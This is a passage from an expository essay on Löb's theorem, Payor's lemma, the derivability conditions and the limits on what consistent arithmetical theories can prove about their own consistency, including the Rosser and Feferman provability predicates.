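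The philosopher Graham Priest (*Inference*, 2021) disputes this comparison. People who restrict the truth schema hold that some of its instances are not true, he points out, whereas the instances of □A→A are all true and T merely fails to prove them. He argues that an axiom system for arithmetic should be able to prove these truths, so the fault must lie in the logic. He suspects modus ponens, the step from X and X→Y to Y, and contraction, the step from X→(X→Y) to X→Y. Lines 4 and 5 give □B→(□B→□A), and line 6 follows by contraction. Some theories without modus ponens prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of their own reflection principle. They also prove both G and ¬G, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply everything. Priest reports that nobody knows whether Henkin's sentence is provable in them.

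That is a lot to give up for reflection. Priest's argument is appealing partly because the everyday word "prove" implies that the conclusion is true. The predicate □ refers only to derivability from a particular list of axioms, and believing that the axioms are true does not make that belief derivable from them. Anyone who wants the instances of reflection for PA can have them without giving up classical logic, because set theory proves that PA is sound.

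### Assuming reflection is not enough

Löb's theorem is easy to misread as a way of proving anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) presents one such misreading as a puzzle. The argument starts by taking Löb's theorem to mean that we can prove A whenever we have □A→A. The deduction theorem then gives (□A→A)→A for every A, which implies ¬□A→A by propositional logic. Every unprovable sentence would therefore be true, and since "2 = 1" is unprovable, it would follow that 2 = 1.

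The error is in the phrase "whenever we have". Löb's theorem requires T to *prove* □A→A. The deduction theorem is about what follows when we add □A→A to T as an axiom, and Löb's theorem does not imply that A follows then. Let A be 2 = 1. Since T refutes A, □A→A is equivalent in T to Con(T). If T is Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. This theory proves □A→A but not A.

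In the discussion of the puzzle, Yudkowsky also asked which step of Löb's proof fails when the extra axiom is added, since the steps look as though they would work just as well with it. Let V be T plus the axiom □A→A, where □ still means provability in T. Lines 1–6 are theorems of T, so V proves them too. Line 7 uses the new axiom, and line 8 gives V ⊢ B. Line 9 would require V ⊢ □B, but D1 gives this only when *T* proves B, and the proof of B that we have depends on an axiom that T lacks. IssaRice's worked solution, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, finds the fault in the corresponding step of the cartoon's proof.

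If A is a contradiction, then B is the Gödel sentence G of T, and V is T plus Con(T). V proves G, since T ⊢ Con(T)→G. But the next line of the supposed proof, □G, is false, because a consistent T does not prove G.

Using V's own provability predicate would restore D1, but line 7 would then need a different axiom. V contains "if T proves A, then A", whereas Löb's theorem for V requires V to prove "if V proves A, then A", which is stronger because V may prove more than T.

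## Other proofs and other forms of Löb's theorem

The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence B that T proves equivalent to □B→A. Putting the box around the whole implication gives a shorter proof. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence E such that T ⊢ E ↔ □(E→A). Informally, E is the sentence "T proves that this sentence implies A". Suppose, as before, that T ⊢ □A→A.

1. T ⊢ E → □(E→A), by the choice of E.
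2. T ⊢ E → □E, because E is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □.
3. T ⊢ E → □A, from lines 1 and 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ E → A, from line 3 and the hypothesis.
5. T ⊢ □(E→A), by D1.
6. T ⊢ E, by the choice of E.
7. T ⊢ A, from lines 4 and 6.

Line 2 uses D3, which gives □(E→A) → □□(E→A). We then use D1 and D2 to replace the inner □(E→A) by E.

The first three lines don't use the hypothesis, and the converse of line 3 is easy. Since A implies E→A, T proves □A → □(E→A), which is □A→E. So T ⊢ E ↔ □A. If we now replace E by □A in the equivalence that defines E, we get

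T ⊢ □A ↔ □(□A→A),

and one direction of this is the formalized version of Löb's theorem. James Payor follows this plan in *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, where he shows that a self-referential sentence is equivalent to □A and then substitutes □A for it.

Andrew Critch shows in *Löb's Lemma* that the standard sentence B also has a simple equivalent: T proves B ↔ (□A→A), again without the hypothesis of the theorem. B and E can each be constructed from the other, since □B can serve as E and E→A can serve as B.

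*Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (2026) uses the equation for E in a much more general setting, with little more than conjunction and operators for "provable" and "refutable". If the equation always has a solution, an abstract form of Löb's theorem follows. The converse fails, since some of these structures satisfy Löb's theorem but lack self-referential sentences.

### A program that looks for proofs about itself

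E can also be a statement about a computer program. Let P be a program that goes through all proofs from the axioms of T and stops when it finds a proof of "if P stops, then A". P has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

Suppose P stops. Then T proves "if P stops, then A", because P has found a proof of it. T also proves "P stops", because we can write out the finite run of P as a formal proof. So T proves A.

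We can formalize this reasoning in T, so T proves "if P stops, then T proves A". If T also proves □A→A, it proves "if P stops, then A". P searches for a proof of this sentence, so it eventually finds one and stops. By the previous paragraph, T then proves A.

The sentence "P stops" can serve as E, since P stops exactly when T proves "if P stops, then A". Here D3 becomes the fact that T proves that any finite run of P can be turned into a proof in T that P stops. When A is 0 = 1, P searches for a proof that it never stops. If T is consistent, P never stops, but T cannot prove this.

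One can also read Löb's theorem as a computable procedure that turns a proof of □A→A into a proof of A. One usually establishes this by checking that each transformation of proofs in Löb's proof is computable. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) instead derives it formally from computable versions of Σ1-completeness and the diagonal lemma. The computable version of Löb's theorem yields the version with □, but whether the converse holds is an open question.

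### Payor's lemma

Payor also found a relative of Löb's theorem with a very short proof:

*If T ⊢ □(□A→A) → A, then T ⊢ A.*

1. T ⊢ A → (□A→A), by propositional logic.
2. T ⊢ □A → □(□A→A), by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □A → A, from line 2 and the hypothesis.
4. T ⊢ □(□A→A), by D1.
5. T ⊢ A, from line 4 and the hypothesis.

The proof doesn't use D3 or the diagonal lemma. Line 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish by citing that theorem, but we don't need to because we can use Payor's hypothesis again.

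Löb assumes that A follows from the provability of A, while Payor assumes that A follows from the provability of □A→A. Payor's hypothesis implies Löb's by line 2, but D1 and D2 alone don't give the converse. We can see this by reading □A as A, which satisfies all three derivability conditions. Löb's hypothesis becomes A→A, which is always provable, so Löb's theorem fails. Payor's hypothesis becomes (A→A)→A, which is equivalent to A, so his lemma still holds. This reading is impossible in arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma would then give a sentence equivalent to its own negation.

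For the standard provability predicate, T proves that □A and □(□A→A) are equivalent, so the hypotheses of Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem are also equivalent. Payor's lemma therefore doesn't prove any sentence that Löb's theorem can't. Applications often still need self-reference to build a sentence A that satisfies the hypothesis. For example, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence A that is equivalent to □(□A→A), and Payor's lemma shows that T proves A. To prove Henkin's sentence H, which is equivalent to □H, we would need Löb's theorem.

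Critch published the lemma on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. He first stated it with an equivalence as the hypothesis, then noticed that the proof uses only one direction. He applies it to groups of programs that cooperate when they can prove suitable facts about each other. He reads □X as "each of several theories proves X", an operator that inherits D1 and D2 directly from the individual theories. By his count, the argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem. Most of this difference disappears if one takes Löb's theorem as known.

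In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, a follow-up from March 2023, Critch lets A be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it verifies that it will. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group cooperates.

Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that the difference may matter more when □ stands for belief and beliefs come in degrees. Löb's theorem equates believing A with believing that one's belief in A would be correct. This is implausible for probabilities, because someone who gives A a very low probability can be confident that this probability is accurate. Demski expects Payor's lemma to generalize better, but he had not found a decision procedure based on it for the probabilistic case.

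### Löb's rule and Löb's axiom

Löb's original theorem is a rule that lets us infer A from □A→A. The formalized version, □(□A→A)→□A, is an axiom that can appear inside other formulas. If D1–D3 hold, each can be derived from the other, as we saw when proving the theorem inside T. To derive the axiom, we apply the rule to the axiom itself, which uses D3 but does not need the diagonal lemma again.

Without D3, the axiom is stronger than the rule, and D3 itself follows from the axiom together with D1 and D2. The proof applies the axiom to the sentence A∧□A.

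1. A → (□X→X), because □X implies □A, which together with A is X.
2. □A → □(□X→X), by D1 and D2.
3. □A → □X, by Löb's axiom for X.
4. □A → □□A, because X implies □A.

The rule does not yield D3 in this way. *Constructive Provability Logic* (2012) shows that in its possible-worlds semantics, the rule is valid without the condition on worlds that corresponds to D3, but the paper's proof of the axiom assumes that condition. However, *Finite model property of pretransitive analogues of (w)K4 and GL* (2024) notes the long-known result that the rule still gives the full logic GL, including the axiom, if D3 is replaced by the weaker principle (A∧□A)→□□A.

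One can also drop or weaken D3 in the proof of the rule itself. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) reports Franco Montagna's result that D3 is unnecessary if the theory proves D2 as one general statement about all formulas and proves that every logical axiom is provable. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves Löb's theorem from a weaker condition of the same kind as D3.

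### Löb's theorem for programs

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, propositions are types and proofs are programs. A proof of A→B is a program that turns an input of type A into an output of type B. Löb's theorem then becomes a principle about recursion, and its meaning depends on what □A stands for.

In guarded recursion, data of type □A is data of type A that becomes available one step later. By the principle (□A→A)→A, we can define something of type A if we only explain how to build it from a copy of itself that arrives one step later. For example, we can define an infinite list of zeros as a 0 followed by the list itself, since we don't need the rest of the list until we have read the first 0. The delay excludes definitions like "x is x", which would never produce any data.

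This principle is stronger than Löb's axiom. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) calls it the Strong Löb Principle and obtains it by adding self-referential formulas to a constructive logic and slightly modifying Löb's proof. It is not a law of provability in arithmetic, because when A is ⊥ it is equivalent to □⊥ in classical logic, so T would prove its own inconsistency.

Kavvos, in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*, develops another reading, in which □A is the type of *code* for programs of type A. Given code for a program that takes the code of an A and returns an A, Löb's axiom produces code for an A that can use its own code. *Rice's theorem, modally typed* (2020) identifies this with Kleene's recursion theorem, which we used to construct P.

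Using this reading, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) conclude in *Löb's theorem* that a total language, in which every program terminates, has no self-interpreter if it satisfies Löb's theorem. A self-interpreter is a program, written in the language itself, that takes the code of any program and returns that program's value. In terms of types, it provides □A→A for every type A. By Löb's theorem, the language would then have a program of every type, including the empty type, which corresponds to a contradiction. But a total language has no program of the empty type, because such a program would have to terminate with a value that doesn't exist.

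They formalized several versions of the theorem in Agda, using a representation of programs in which every program carries its type. To show that these versions are consistent, they wrote functions that interpret the represented programs in Agda. This doesn't conflict with their conclusion, because Agda is interpreting another language. Set theory can prove Con(PA) for a similar reason.

In the same year, however, Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg presented a self-interpreter for System Fω, a language in which every program terminates. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that almost any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter in their sense. Bauer constructed one for System T, a very weak language, and admitted that his construction abused the definition. I take this to show that Löb's theorem excludes self-interpreters only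 if the representation of code satisfies the conditions used in the theorem's proof, which Brown and Palsberg's definition doesn't require.

### Truth in all models of a certain kind

The derivability conditions do not require □A to be about proofs. By the completeness theorem, T proves A exactly when A holds in every model of T, so □A could also mean "A is true in every model of T". If T is strong enough to prove the completeness theorem, the second incompleteness theorem becomes the statement that if T has a model, then T has a model in which "T has no model" is true.

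*Provability Logic: models within models in Peano Arithmetic* (2021) carries this out for PA. It defines □A as "A is true in every coded model of PA" and proves D1–D3 by arguments about models. This formula is more complex than Σ1, so D3 does not follow from Σ1-completeness here.

In *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) prove new theorems by restricting the models of second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers. An ω-model consists of the ordinary natural numbers and some collection of sets of them. A βₙ-model is an ω-model that also gives the correct truth value to every statement about its sets that has up to n alternating quantifiers over sets. A β₁-model is called a β-model. A single set of numbers can code a countable model, so one model can be an element of another.

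John Steel proved that if a suitable theory T has a coded ω-model, then it has one in which "T has no coded ω-model" is true. Patrick Lutz and James Walsh proved the corresponding theorem for βₙ-models. Both proofs used the fact that certain sequences of ever less complex sets cannot be infinite. Suzuki and Yokoyama replace these arguments with a single proof from D1–D3. They let □A mean "A is true in every coded βₙ-model of T" and verify these conditions over ACA₀, a theory whose axioms include the existence of every set defined by an arithmetical formula.

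- For D1, if ACA₀ proves A, then A is true in every βₙ-model, because ACA₀ proves that all these models satisfy its axioms.
- For D2, if A→B and A are both true in a model, so is B.
- For D3, suppose that A is true in every βₙ-model of T, and let M be one of them. Let M′ be an element of M that, according to M, is a βₙ-model of T. Because M gives the correct truth values to the relevant statements, M′ really is a βₙ-model of T. So A is true in M′, and M satisfies the statement that it is. Hence □A is true in M.

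The formalized second incompleteness theorem, ¬□⊥→¬□¬□⊥, now means that if T has a coded βₙ-model, then it has one in which "T has no coded βₙ-model" is true. Steel's theorem is the case n = 0.

The axioms of T need not have a mechanical test here, as long as a formula with at most n + 1 alternating quantifiers over sets, beginning with "for all sets", defines them. Suzuki and Yokoyama point out that, as a result, M may satisfy "T has no βₙ-model" and still contain a βₙ-model of T, because sentences that are not axioms of T may satisfy the defining formula in M.

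Suzuki and Yokoyama also use Gödel's theorem to prove the kind of fact that the earlier proofs started from. They add to ACA₀ the axiom that there is an infinite sequence of β-models M₀, M₁, M₂, …, each containing the next. This theory proves that M₀ contains such a sequence, built from M₁ and its successors, and that M₀ satisfies all the theory's axioms. The theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and ACA₀ proves that no such sequence exists.

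## What a consistent theory can and cannot prove about itself

Arithmetic can express many claims about T's proofs besides Con(T), and Gödel's and Löb's theorems settle which of them a consistent T can prove.

### Claims that something has no proof

By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. Nor does T prove that any other sentence is unprovable. We have seen that ¬□G implies Con(T), and the same argument gives T ⊢ ¬□A → Con(T) for every sentence A, because a contradiction implies every sentence.

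If T proved ¬□A for even one sentence A, it would also prove Con(T), so a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modal form □◇A→□B, which means that if T proves that some sentence is consistent with T, T proves every sentence.

For any sentence A, T also can't prove the claim that it doesn't prove both A and ¬A. Proofs of A and ¬A give a proof of ⊥, and a proof of ⊥ gives proofs of both, so this claim is equivalent in T to Con(T).

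Logicians prove that particular sentences are unprovable in T by using a stronger theory or assuming that T is consistent. For example, T proves Con(T)→¬□G and Con(T)→¬□Con(T). The assumption Con(T) is not always enough. If T is Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬Con(T), but it can't derive this unprovability from Con(T). The sentence ¬□¬Con(T) expresses the consistency of T + Con(T), so if T proved Con(T)→¬□¬Con(T), then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out because T + Con(T) is consistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) states that T does not prove that if T is consistent, then so is T + Con(T).

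### Claims that something has a proof

By D1, T proves □A whenever it proves A. If T is Σ1-sound, the converse also holds, because □A is a Σ1 sentence and so is true if T proves it, which means that T proves A. But a Σ1-sound T proves the corresponding implication, □□A→□A, only when it proves A. If T proves this implication, Löb's theorem applied to the sentence □A gives T ⊢ □A, and T ⊢ A follows by Σ1-soundness.

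A consistent theory T proves the reflection instance □A→A exactly when it proves A. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A→A by propositional logic, and the converse is Löb's theorem.

T can prove that its theorems are closed under its rules. D2 states this for the step from A and A→B to B, and T also proves it as one general statement about all formulas. By D3, T also proves that if A has a proof, then so does □A. These facts are about joining and extending proofs, so T can prove them without proving that its axioms are true or even consistent. They would still hold if T were inconsistent, and so would Con(T)→¬□Con(T).

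### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

Let T be consistent, and let U be T + ¬Con(T). T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent, so U has the same theorems as T + ¬G, which we already know is consistent but not Σ1-sound.

U also proves its own inconsistency. Every proof in T is also a proof in U, and T can prove this, so T ⊢ ¬Con(T) → ¬Con(U). U contains T and has ¬Con(T) as an axiom, so U ⊢ ¬Con(U).

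The second incompleteness theorem therefore can't show, from consistency alone, that a theory leaves its consistency undecided. U is consistent and refutes Con(U).

U also gives a quick test for claims about provability in T. U proves everything T proves, and it proves □A for every sentence A. So if T is consistent, it can prove only claims that are compatible with every sentence having a proof in T. ¬□A fails this test for every A, while D2 and D3 pass.

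Löb's theorem is particularly easy to see for U. Here □ᵤA means "U proves A". Since U proves □ᵤA for every A, the reflection instance □ᵤA→A is equivalent to A in U. U therefore proves the instance exactly when it proves A.

### PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent

Some consistency claims for PA fall between these extremes. A theory is *reflexive* if it proves the consistency of every finite subset of its axioms. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Andrzej Mostowski with proving that PA and all its consistent extensions in the same language are reflexive.

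*Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (Joosten, 2016) lists several ways of stating reflexivity, which are equivalent for strong theories such as PA. One of them uses Conₙ(PA), the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 uses only axioms with codes up to n and formulas of complexity up to n. Complexity here is roughly the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". PA proves Conₙ(PA) for each particular n.

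1. Arithmetic has no truth predicate for all its sentences, but it has one for those of complexity up to n. Call this predicate Trₙ. PA proves A ↔ Trₙ(⌜A⌝) for each such sentence A.
2. Only finitely many axioms have codes up to n. PA proves each of them, so it proves that those of complexity up to n satisfy Trₙ.
3. PA proves that the logical axioms satisfy Trₙ and that the rules preserve it. (For formulas with free variables, we require truth for all values of the variables.)
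4. By induction on the length of a proof, every line satisfies Trₙ. The induction formula contains Trₙ, and PA has an induction axiom for it.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, so it is not the last line of such a proof.

A proof that a finite set F of axioms is consistent must also cover derivations that use formulas more complex than the axioms. Grobner sketches an argument that chooses the truth predicate to suit the derivation. This works for any particular derivation, but a proof of Con(F) has to cover all derivations at once, including nonstandard ones. PA can prove Con(F) by first proving a version of Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which turns any derivation into one without detours. The complexity of the remaining formulas has a bound that depends only on F and the conclusion, so one truth predicate is enough.

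The lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* restate the result: PA proves γ→Con({γ}) for every sentence γ. So no consistent theory with finitely many axioms contains PA. If one did, it would prove the conjunction γ of its axioms, and therefore its own consistency. IΣ1, by contrast, has a finite axiomatization, as Saitou and Noguchi mention, so it is not reflexive. If it were, it would prove the consistency of a finite set of axioms equivalent to its own.

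### Why the partial proofs do not give Con(PA)

Let Conₙ(PA) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 in PA falls under the bound n. Any proof of 0 = 1 would use finitely many axioms and formulas, so it would fall under some n. PA can prove this, so Con(PA) is equivalent in PA to "for all n, Conₙ(PA)". PA proves Con₀(PA), Con₁(PA), Con₂(PA) and so on, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove the general statement, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

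But these are infinitely many proofs, and they use truth predicates and induction axioms of ever greater complexity. A proof of Con(PA) would have to be a single finite proof. We can't combine the arguments by using one truth predicate for all sentences, because no arithmetical formula defines such a predicate.

PA even proves that it has all the partial proofs. Constructing a proof of Conₙ(PA) from n is a mechanical procedure, and PA proves that it works:

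PA ⊢ for all n, □Conₙ(PA).

PA proves "for all n, PA proves Conₙ(PA)". To get from this to "for all n, Conₙ(PA)", which amounts to Con(PA), PA would also have to prove "for all n, if PA proves Conₙ(PA), then Conₙ(PA)". PA proves this reflection statement for each particular n, because it proves Conₙ(PA) itself. But if it proved the general statement, it would prove Con(PA), which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov nevertheless regards such uniform families of proofs as a consistency proof that PA can formalize.

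Grobner gives a simpler example of the same gap. We have seen that for each number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and that T would do so even if it were inconsistent. T can also prove the general statement that, for all x, T has a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". This statement is true even if T is inconsistent, so it can't imply Con(T).

Nonstandard models show how ¬Con(PA) can hold even though PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent. A model of PA + ¬Con(PA) has an element that satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of 0 = 1". Since the model also satisfies the consistency statement for each finite part of PA, this "proof" must use a nonstandard axiom, one whose code is larger than every ordinary number. By Mostowski's result, PA + ¬Con(PA) is also reflexive, so it proves that each of its finite parts is consistent, although it also proves that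 the whole theory is inconsistent.

### Two theories cannot prove each other consistent

T and another theory V can't prove each other's consistency either, if both are consistent. We have seen that every Π1 sentence proved by a consistent theory is true, and the argument formalizes this fact in T. Write □ᵥA for "V proves A", and suppose that V proves a Π1 sentence π.

1. T ⊢ □ᵥπ, because this is a true Σ1 sentence.
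2. T ⊢ ¬π→□ᵥ¬π, because ¬π is Σ1 and T can prove that V proves every true Σ1 sentence.
3. T ⊢ ¬π→□ᵥ⊥, from lines 1 and 2, by combining the proofs of π and ¬π.
4. T ⊢ Con(V)→π, by contraposition.

Now suppose that T ⊢ Con(V) and V ⊢ Con(T). Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, so we can take it as π, and line 4 becomes T ⊢ Con(V)→Con(T). Then T ⊢ Con(T), and T is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. The same argument with T and V exchanged shows that V is inconsistent too.

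Longer circles fail for the same reason. If T proves V consistent and V proves a third theory consistent, then, by line 4, T proves the third theory consistent. We can therefore shorten the circle until T proves its own consistency.

A program can list an infinite sequence of sound extensions T₀, T₁, T₂, … of PA in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) attribute this result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. But if the extensions in a sequence are consistent, PA cannot prove that the sequence has this property. Löb's theorem gives a short proof of this limitation.

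Suppose PA proved "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)", and let A be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". We can show in PA that □A implies A. If PA proves A, so does each Tₙ, since every Tₙ contains PA. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, but it also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so A holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. Since PA is sound, all the theories are inconsistent.

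A stronger form of soundness rules out even the unprovable sequences. Call a theory Σ2-sound if all its theorems of the form "there is an x such that for all y, …" are true, where the rest of the sentence has only bounded quantifiers. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of Σ2-sound theories that each contain a modest amount of arithmetic and prove the next one Σ2-sound. Łełyk and Walsh showed that for sequences too complex for a program to list, whether one exists can depend on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

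### Adding consistency as an axiom

If T is Σ1-sound, adding Con(T) to it gives a consistent theory T′. T′ proves in one line that T is consistent, which T itself doesn't prove. But by the second incompleteness theorem, T′ doesn't prove the stronger statement Con(T′).

We can repeat the step, since T′ is also Σ1-sound. Suppose T′ proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then T proves "¬Con(T) or σ", which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence and so is true. Since Con(T) is true, σ must be true as well. The next theory, T′ + Con(T′), proves Con(T′) but not its own consistency, and so on. If a theory is consistent but not Σ1-sound, even the first step can fail. For example, the theory U from above proves ¬Con(U), so adding Con(U) to it makes it inconsistent.

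Gentzen's theory proves Con(PA) without containing PA. The web page *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gives a simpler example, a theory of arithmetic with the added axiom "ZFC is consistent", where ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory. This theory lacks most of set theory, but it proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself does not prove if it is consistent.

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence C that expresses the consistency of T *together with C*, so that T ⊢ C ↔ Con(T + C). One could try to get the whole sequence at once by adding C to T as an axiom, but T + C proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Hence T proves ¬C.

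### If we know that PA is sound, why doesn't PA prove it?

Arbital's page on Löb's theorem describes PA as having a problem of self-trust. If we can see that every instance of □A→A is true, it may look like a defect that PA proves only the instances where it also proves A.

We believe that every theorem of PA is true. No single arithmetical sentence expresses this, and the instances of □A→A only approximate it. We believe these instances because we think we understand the natural numbers and can see that the axioms describe them correctly.

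Not all mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent. Chow (2018) recalls in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, asked the audience of a 2010 lecture to take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced a proof that it is. He withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error.

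Believing PA's axioms does not make that belief derivable from them, as noted in the reply to Priest. Set theory can prove that PA is sound because it can treat the natural numbers as a single object and define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, whereas PA has only the separate predicates Trₙ. Chow identifies the additional commitment as the view that formulas with arbitrarily many alternating quantifiers express meaningful properties of numbers. Someone who accepts this has good reason to believe that PA is sound, but stating PA's axioms does not require it.

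We can also add all the instances of □A→A for PA as new axioms. The resulting theory proves more, but it still proves its own instance of □A→A only when it proves A. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved all of its own instances would prove every sentence. Better axioms for PA therefore could not remove this limitation. The only consistent theories that can prove their own consistency are those too weak for the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem, such as Dan Willard's self-verifying systems. Research on agents that act on what they can prove, and need to trust their own proofs, starts from these limits.

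The table lists results on what a consistent T containing IΣ1 can and cannot prove about itself. Solovay's completeness theorems give the full answer for claims built from □ and the logical connectives.

| Claim | In symbols | When does T prove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | Con(T) | Never | Second incompleteness theorem |
| T does not prove A | ¬□A | Never, for any A | It implies Con(T) |
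| T does not prove both A and ¬A | ¬(□A∧□¬A) | Never, for any A | It is equivalent to Con(T) |
| T proves A | □A | Whenever T ⊢ A, and only then if T is Σ1-sound | D1; □A is Σ1 |
| If T proves A, then A | □A→A | Exactly when T ⊢ A | Löb's theorem |
| T is closed under modus ponens | □(A→B)→(□A→□B) | Always | D2 |
| If T proves A, it proves □A | □A→□□A | Always | D3 |
| If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T) | Con(T)→¬□Con(T) | Always | Formalized second incompleteness theorem |
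| A finite part F of T is consistent | Con(F) | For every F if T is PA, but not if T is IΣ1 | Partial truth predicates |
| T is inconsistent | ¬Con(T) | Only for some T that are not Σ1-sound, such as PA + ¬Con(PA) | ¬Con(T) is a false Σ1 sentence |

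## How the result depends on the formula chosen for provability

The results so far are about the standard provability predicate. The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent T does not prove the formula ¬□⊥. We read this as "T does not prove its own consistency" because □ describes proofs in T. The choice of formula hardly matters for the first theorem, which concludes only that T leaves some sentence undecided. It matters a great deal for the second, because some other formulas are true of exactly the same numbers as the standard predicate, the codes of T's theorems, and yet T proves that they do not apply to ⊥.

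### Rosser's predicate

Rosser's version of the first theorem uses such a formula. Let □ᴿA be the sentence "A has a proof in T, and no proof of ¬A has the same or a smaller code". In symbols, this is

∃p (Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) ∧ ∀q ≤ p ¬Prf(q, ⌜¬A⌝)).

If T is consistent, the negation of a theorem has no proof, so the second clause makes no difference and □ᴿA is true exactly when T ⊢ A. The sentence □ᴿA is also Σ1, so T proves it whenever it is true. Hence if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □ᴿA, which is condition D1.

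For a consistent T, the new predicate also obeys a rule that the standard one does not: if T ⊢ ¬A, then T ⊢ ¬□ᴿA. Let k be the code of a proof of ¬A. Any p that makes □ᴿA true must be smaller than k. There are finitely many such numbers, and T can check that none of them codes a proof of A. Since T ⊢ ¬⊥, the rule gives

T ⊢ ¬□ᴿ⊥.

In fact, PA already proves this sentence for every Rosser predicate of T, as *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) notes.

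A proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ in T is no reason to trust T. The sentence means that no proof of 0 = 1 comes before the first proof of 0 ≠ 1. Since 0 ≠ 1 has a proof only a few lines long, the sentence would normally also be true of an inconsistent theory whose shortest proof of a contradiction was a thousand pages long.

D2 and D3 cannot both hold for □ᴿ if T is consistent. Together with D1, they would let us repeat the proof of the second theorem for □ᴿ, and T would not prove ¬□ᴿ⊥. D2 might fail when A→B and A each have a proof that comes before any proof of its negation. Joining these proofs gives a proof of B with a larger code, and T may be unable to rule out an earlier proof of ¬B. Whether either condition holds depends on how one orders the proofs. Toshiyasu Arai constructed some Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3.

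Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable in Rosser's sense" gives a *Rosser sentence* R, with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬□ᴿR. If T ⊢ R, then T ⊢ □ᴿR by D1, so T ⊢ ¬R. If T ⊢ ¬R, then T ⊢ ¬□ᴿR by the rule above, so T ⊢ R. Therefore a consistent T neither proves nor refutes R. The argument also applies to theories that are not Σ1-sound, such as T + ¬Con(T), which refutes its own Gödel sentence.

R is also weaker than Con(T), whereas G is equivalent to it. T can formalize the argument just given, so it proves that Con(T) implies both ¬□R and ¬□¬R. The first implies ¬□ᴿR and therefore R. The second expresses the consistency of T + R. So if T + R proved Con(T), it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. T would then prove ¬R, which we have ruled out. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed in 1979 that whether all Rosser sentences for a given predicate are equivalent in T also depends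 on the predicate.

### Feferman's cautious list of axioms

Solomon Feferman's 1960 construction keeps the usual definition of a proof but changes the description of the axioms. Let PAₓ be the set of axioms of PA with codes up to x, and let π(x) be the formula "x codes an axiom of PA, and PAₓ is consistent". Informally, we list the axioms of PA in order and stop if the next one would make the list inconsistent.

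If PA is consistent, the list never stops, and π is true of exactly the axioms of PA. PA also proves π(n) for each particular axiom with code n, because it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Let □πA mean that A has a proof from axioms that satisfy π. PA then proves ¬□π⊥ as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of ⊥ from axioms that satisfy π.
2. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let m be the largest of their codes. (If it uses none, logic alone is inconsistent, and PA can refute this.)
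3. Since m satisfies π, the set PAₘ is consistent.
4. But all the axioms in the proof belong to PAₘ, which is a contradiction.

PA proves that each particular axiom satisfies π, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove that all of them do, because that statement is equivalent to Con(PA). This is how the two consistency statements can differ. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* cites them as an example of two correct descriptions of the same axioms giving non-equivalent consistency statements.

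D1 holds for □π because a proof in PA uses finitely many axioms, each of which PA proves to satisfy π. D2 holds because proofs of A→B and A can still be joined into a proof of B. So D3 must fail. The predicate does satisfy σ→□πσ for every Σ1 sentence σ. For the standard predicate, D3 is a case of this because □A is Σ1. But □πA is not Σ1, because it puts the consistency of PAₓ, a "for all" statement, inside the scope of "there is a proof". Feferman proved that the second incompleteness theorem holds for every provability predicate built in the usual way from a Σ1 description of the axioms.

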